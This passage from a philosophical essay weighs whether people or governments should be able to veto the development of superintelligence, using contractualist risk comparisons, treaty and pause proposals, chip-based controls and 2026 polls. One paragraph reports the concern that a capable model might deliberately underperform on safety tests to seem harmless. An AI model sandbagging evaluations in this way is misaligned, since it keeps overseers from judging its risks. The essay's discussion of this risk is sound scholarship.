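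Even then, other considerations can count against her veto. Quinn's argument requires that her say over her own life sometimes prevail over other people's greater needs, but not that it always prevail. A ban is also worse than letting patients die, because it stops people who are trying to save them. If the danger to her is small enough, their deaths can justify overriding her refusal. This amounts to giving extra weight to the harm she fears.

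A numerical example shows how giving extra weight to causing deaths differs from an absolute veto. Suppose that launching superintelligence now, instead of in five years, would prevent half of the 310 million deaths in that period, or 155 million, and that five more years of research would remove all of the danger. The first assumption is generous to launching now, and the second is generous to waiting. A launch with a 1% chance of killing everyone would cause 80 million deaths on average. If causing a death counted the same as failing to prevent one, the launch would be justified. If causing a death counted five times as much, the 80 million would weigh as heavily as 400 million, and it would be better to wait. At a risk of 0.1%, the average would be 8 million deaths, or 40 million after weighting, so the launch would be justified again. At 10%, the average would be 800 million deaths, and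 waiting would be better even without the extra weight. An absolute veto would forbid the launch at all three levels of risk.

These sums leave out the value of humanity's future, and they add up deaths in a way that people who believe in individual rights may reject. Nobody has established that five is the right multiplier. McMahan, who did much to clarify the distinction, was unsure how much moral weight it has. In a passage reproduced in *doing and allowing*, he found it hard to believe that how a person acts on one occasion could matter more than an entire human life lost as a result. Someone who shares his doubt will choose a multiplier close to one, while someone who agrees with Quinn will choose a larger one. Either of them could justify a launch at some level of risk, so the woman's protection would depend heavily on who estimated the danger.

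## Weaker rights than a veto, and how to break a deadlock

The healthy woman and the dying man each object to what the other wants, but someone still has to decide whether companies may build superintelligence. A government could disregard both objections and choose whatever gives people the most total years of life. It could leave things as they are until the two agree, or it could compare their objections and act on the stronger one.

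Suppose, as before, that she has 50 years left and he has two, that success would add 20 years to each life, and that failure would kill them both at once. They have 52 years between them now and would have 92 after a success. With a probability *x* of failure, building superintelligence gives them more years in total if

92(1 − *x*) > 52, which means *x* < 1 − 52/92 ≈ 43%.

That limit depends on how many people are on each side. It falls to 31% with nine people like her and one like him, and rises to 75% with nine like him and one like her. In the second case, a company could expose her to a 70% risk of death because the others outnumbered her, which is the kind of outcome she wanted a veto to prevent.

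Leaving things as they are would not settle the matter, because she and the man disagree about what the status quo is. A government could adopt one of their answers as the default, but it would then be deciding the dispute without considering anyone's reasons.

### Whose complaint is strongest

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, a theory that compares people's reasons one by one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A person's complaint against a principle is her objection to the burden it places on her. She can't reasonably reject the principle because of that complaint if every alternative would place a heavier burden on somebody else.

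*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) discusses one of Scanlon's examples, in which a worker in a television transmitter room has had an accident and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can save him only by cutting the signal for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. They should cut it even if millions of people are watching, because missing part of a match is a tiny loss compared with his pain, and the viewers cannot add their complaints together.

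Under this theory the woman loses her veto, but she can still demand that others compare her complaint with the strongest one on the other side. If companies build superintelligence, she expects to lose 50 − 70(1 − *x*) = 70*x* − 20 years. If governments block it, the man expects to lose 22(1 − *x*) − 2 = 20 − 22*x* years. Her loss disappears below a risk of 29%, and his above 91%. Her loss is larger than his if

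70*x* − 20 > 20 − 22*x*, which means *x* > 40/92 ≈ 43%.

This is the same 43% as before, because with one person on each side, comparing the losses amounts to adding up the years. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) raises a similar worry, that contractualists who judge by expected outcomes may end up recommending ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The two methods give different answers when more people are involved. Ranking still gives 43% if nine million people share the man's complaint, because their numbers don't add weight against the woman's.

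In a real population, the strongest complaints would come from the people with the most and the least time left to live. If a newborn has 80 years left and a patient has only days, the newborn's complaint is stronger once the risk passes 33%.

Ranking ignores the number of people affected, even when it seems to matter. Derek Parfit imagined that a person called Blue and a million others will all die at 30. Doctors can either let Blue live to 70 or let everyone live to 35. Blue has the strongest complaint, since he would lose 35 years if the doctors helped everyone, while each of the others would lose only five if they helped him. Parfit thought it clearly false that they should help Blue alone. Similarly, it seems wrong to treat a ban that takes 20 years of life from one patient as no worse than a ban that takes 20 years from each of millions of patients.

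Partial aggregation is a compromise that lets numbers count only when the losses are close enough in size. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes it as the view that many somewhat less serious harms can together outweigh a serious one, but trivial harms never can. Losing 20 years is much closer to losing 50 than missing a football match is to agony, so on this view the number of dying patients would probably count. The number of healthy people would count too, and there are far more of them.

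### Judging before or after the outcome

All these figures use expected losses, which differ from what each person would actually lose. The woman loses 50 years if AI kills her, and the man loses 20 if a ban keeps a working cure from him. In philosophy, *ex ante* reasoning means judging a principle by people's prospects beforehand, and *ex post* reasoning means judging it by how their lives turn out.

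Scanlon originally favoured judging by outcomes, but this brings back the problem of paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Bob, who enjoys the benefits of cars until a careful driver kills him while he is walking his dog. In hindsight, he would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive. Since his death is far worse than the inconvenience a ban would cause anyone else, his complaint seems strong enough to forbid driving.

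Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging beforehand. In one of his examples, retold in Rüger (2018), *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. With the second vaccine, some children would almost certainly die, about 1,000 on average. Anyone who judges by outcomes therefore has to choose the first vaccine, because a paralysed leg is a smaller loss to a child than death.

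Frick asks what a doctor would choose for a single child, Ann, if only her interests mattered. Suppose that a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The safer vaccine is worth 8 to Ann and the riskier one 9.99, so the doctor would give her the riskier one. The same reasoning holds for every other child. If one of them died, the doctor could truthfully say that she had done what was best for that child. Scanlon later changed his position and credited an early version of Frick's article.

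Rüger finds the argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weak and 25 made of heavy glass. Someone has to choose whether the villain shoots into the weak box, killing Zeta, or into the other 25, whose cracking glass will scar the hostages and reduce the value of each life from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists would save Zeta. But if the boxes are painted over so that nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots into the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots into the others. Judging beforehand therefore favours killing whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should make it acceptable to kill that person.

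The uncertainty in Rüger's puzzle is about who will die, whereas the main uncertainty about superintelligence is whether everyone will. The woman knows that a catastrophe would kill her too. A developer could tell her what the doctor says about Ann only if the risk were below 29%. If it were between 29% and 43%, he would have to admit that he had acted against her interests for the man's sake.

Whether the victims can be identified matters more on the other side. Roughly 4% of people now alive would die during a five-year pause, and most of them do not know it yet. If complaints are judged beforehand, someone with an average chance of dying has a complaint only about 4% as strong as that of a patient who is sure to die, although the number of deaths is the same whether or not anyone can name the victims. The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz showed how odd this can be with an example of a hundred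 workers in a field that contains a mine. One person can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. If he doesn't disarm it, one worker is certain to suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker has only a 1% chance of being injured, so judging beforehand makes the pneumonia the stronger complaint.

Judging by outcomes without regard to their probability is no better. The woman's possible loss of 50 years would outweigh the man's 20 even if the risk were one in a billion, so she would have something close to an absolute veto. Counting a complaint at full strength only if somebody is certain to suffer the harm would avoid this, but then a vaccine that was certain to kill one child would face a full complaint, while a machine with a 90% chance of killing everyone would not. Steuwer objects to a similar distinction with the example of a coin that might land on its edge. If either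 heads or tails would harm somebody, and the edge nobody, harm is not quite certain, but the remote chance of the coin landing on its edge should hardly change what people may do.

Steuwer himself defends a version of judging beforehand, but he thinks those who judge by outcomes should reduce each complaint by the improbability of the harm. The woman's complaint is then 50*x* and the man's is 20(1 − *x*), so hers is stronger above 29%. The three methods compare as follows, with her loss in years given before his:

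| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected loss, judged beforehand | Possible loss, multiplied by its chance | Possible loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Build: she gains 13, he would lose 17.8 | Build: 5 against 18 | Block: 50 against 20 |
| 35% | Build: 4.5 against 12.3 | Block: 17.5 against 13 | Block: 50 against 20 |
| 50% | Block: 15 against 9 | Block: 25 against 10 | Block: 50 against 20 |

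At 35%, the first two methods disagree because judging beforehand subtracts the 20 years the woman might gain from the 50 she might lose. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether she wants those extra years. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing from modern life, so even beforehand he expects only danger from planes. A contractualist can tell him that he benefits from living in a society where everyone may pursue their own goals, even if doing so exposes others to small risks. That reply is fair when the risk is as small as being hit by falling debris, but it is a poor one when somebody faces a 10% chance of death.

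Contractualists could also set Jeb aside, because Scanlon tests principles by the reasons people generally have, and most people would like more years of healthy life. But few of them have agreed to risk the years they have to get more, so a developer shouldn't simply subtract the gain from the risk. The philosopher Suikkanen looks for a middle way that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Even this may not end every deadlock. Thomas Nagel thought that, given how unequal the world is, any principle for helping the poor might be one that either the rich or the destitute could reasonably reject.

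### Making developers prove safety

Under a defeasible veto, the woman's refusal would put the burden of proof on developers, so she wouldn't need to show that superintelligence would kill her. Häggström thinks developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. Drug companies already have to do something similar before they sell a new drug.

It is harder to say how small the risk must be. Ranking the two complaints would let a company proceed at a risk of 25%, which few people would call safe. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction and would kill millions of times fewer people. The ranking can't support a standard that strict without a further premise, such as the view that killing someone is harder to justify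 than letting someone die.

Developers might also be unable to prove that a model is safe. Häggström describes the 2023 first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI tested models for skill at hacking, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, persuading people and acting on their own. OpenAI then followed its own rules about which models it could release. He objects that no finite set of tests can cover every situation that will arise when a model is in use. A capable model might also do badly on a test to seem harmless, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that it isn't deceiving them.

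If he is right, a defeasible veto would work like an absolute one until somebody invented better tests. The woman may be content with that, since a company that can't show its product is safe has no obvious right to endanger her with it. The man could fairly call it a ban in effect. He could ask for a standard that developers have some prospect of meeting, and a rule requiring the regulator to give permission once they meet it.

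The judge would have to be independent of the companies. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that the major developers have signed an accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews, but the accord is voluntary. She also reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but the woman could not have required it to.

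### Delaying until conditions are met

In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence proposed something close to a suspensive veto. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do it "safely and controllably", and also "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures.

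The condition about scientists addresses the complaint that companies are endangering people, and the condition about the public addresses the complaint that nobody asked them. Neither condition gives an individual a veto. If most experts and most of the public were satisfied, the prohibition would end even if the woman still objected. Much would depend on how broad the scientific consensus had to be. If it had to be unanimous, a few stubborn researchers could block it for decades, which would give them the kind of veto that the Statement does not give to everyone else.

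A pause is easier to justify to the man than a permanent ban, even though it may be no better for him. Suppose a five-year pause would reduce the risk to 5%. He would die before it ended, so he would lose as much as under a ban. The woman would expect to live 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 5, or about 67 more years, so launching now would deprive her of a much safer launch later. Judged before the outcome is known, her complaint against launching now would outweigh his against waiting once the present risk passed about 25%, compared with 43% for a permanent ban. The case for a pause is weaker if five years of research would leave the risk above 5%.

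Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would implement such a prohibition. It would forbid training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid training another like it from scratch. People could keep using existing AI.

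Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last decades. They admit that it would mean giving up beneficial AI and could create openings for authoritarian governments, though they think the present course creates more of them. A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the treaty. This might be the only practical way to enforce it, but it would give most of the people at risk little say over when the halt ended.

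The calls to slow down in 2026, including the July statement by employees of AI companies, mostly asked for less than a prohibition. By October even company leaders wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump feared that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A slowdown would hurt patients less than a prohibition would. But unless somebody states what developers must achieve before they speed up again, an objector can't tell when her complaint has been met, and slower development may reach the same danger later.

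### A veto for each government

Governments could hold vetoes on their citizens' behalf. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider equipping AI chips with a processor that enforces internationally agreed rules. In their basic design, every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, has to sign each new set of rules. The rules expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without valid rules locks down. So that no single approver can shut down the whole industry by refusing to sign, some fraction of the others, such as a majority, can extend the existing rules.

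They then suggest possibly leaving this power to block everything in place. AI development would need the consent of all major stakeholders, which they think some people could see as justified for something with "potentially existential implications for humanity". Chips used for AI research could stop when the rules expired, while chips that run existing systems could fall back on a basic set of rules and keep working, so a hospital would not lose its software because two governments had quarrelled. This would also settle in advance what happens during a deadlock, which the woman and the man could never agree on.

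A unanimity rule can favour either side, depending on what requires everyone's agreement. If governments must all agree to any new restriction, the government least worried about AI decides how strict the rules are, whereas if they must all agree for research to continue, the most worried government decides whether it does. Aarne and Petrie note that anyone whose approval is required could also demand concessions in return, but add that some people might welcome this as a way to win greater safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

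They also consider letting a large majority of states decide. That would keep one state from blocking a needed rule, but the majority could use its votes against a single country, for instance by slowing down the chips it relies on, so major powers would probably insist on a veto. Smaller countries might have to share one as a bloc, and the woman would have only as much influence as her government gave her.

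### How many people would object

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that 64% thought the speed of AI development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

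The 8% represent more than 20 million American adults, so if each person had a veto, both sides would have plenty of people willing to use it.

According to Pointer, 70% of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of people aged 60 and over. This is only weak support for Bostrom's view that older people have more reason to want superintelligence soon, because most of the older group also thought development was too fast. The gap may just be because younger people are more worried about finding work.

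People who think AI is developing too fast may have reasons other than the risk of extinction. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job, a serious complaint that money could partly answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes another poll from the same month, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Their answers fit a suspensive veto better than an absolute one, although neither poll shows that people think a single refusal should be enough.

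Both polls also left out people outside the United States, who are the great majority of those at risk. Häggström would accept the consent of a solid majority of the world's population in place of everyone's, but these polls can't show whether developers would get it.
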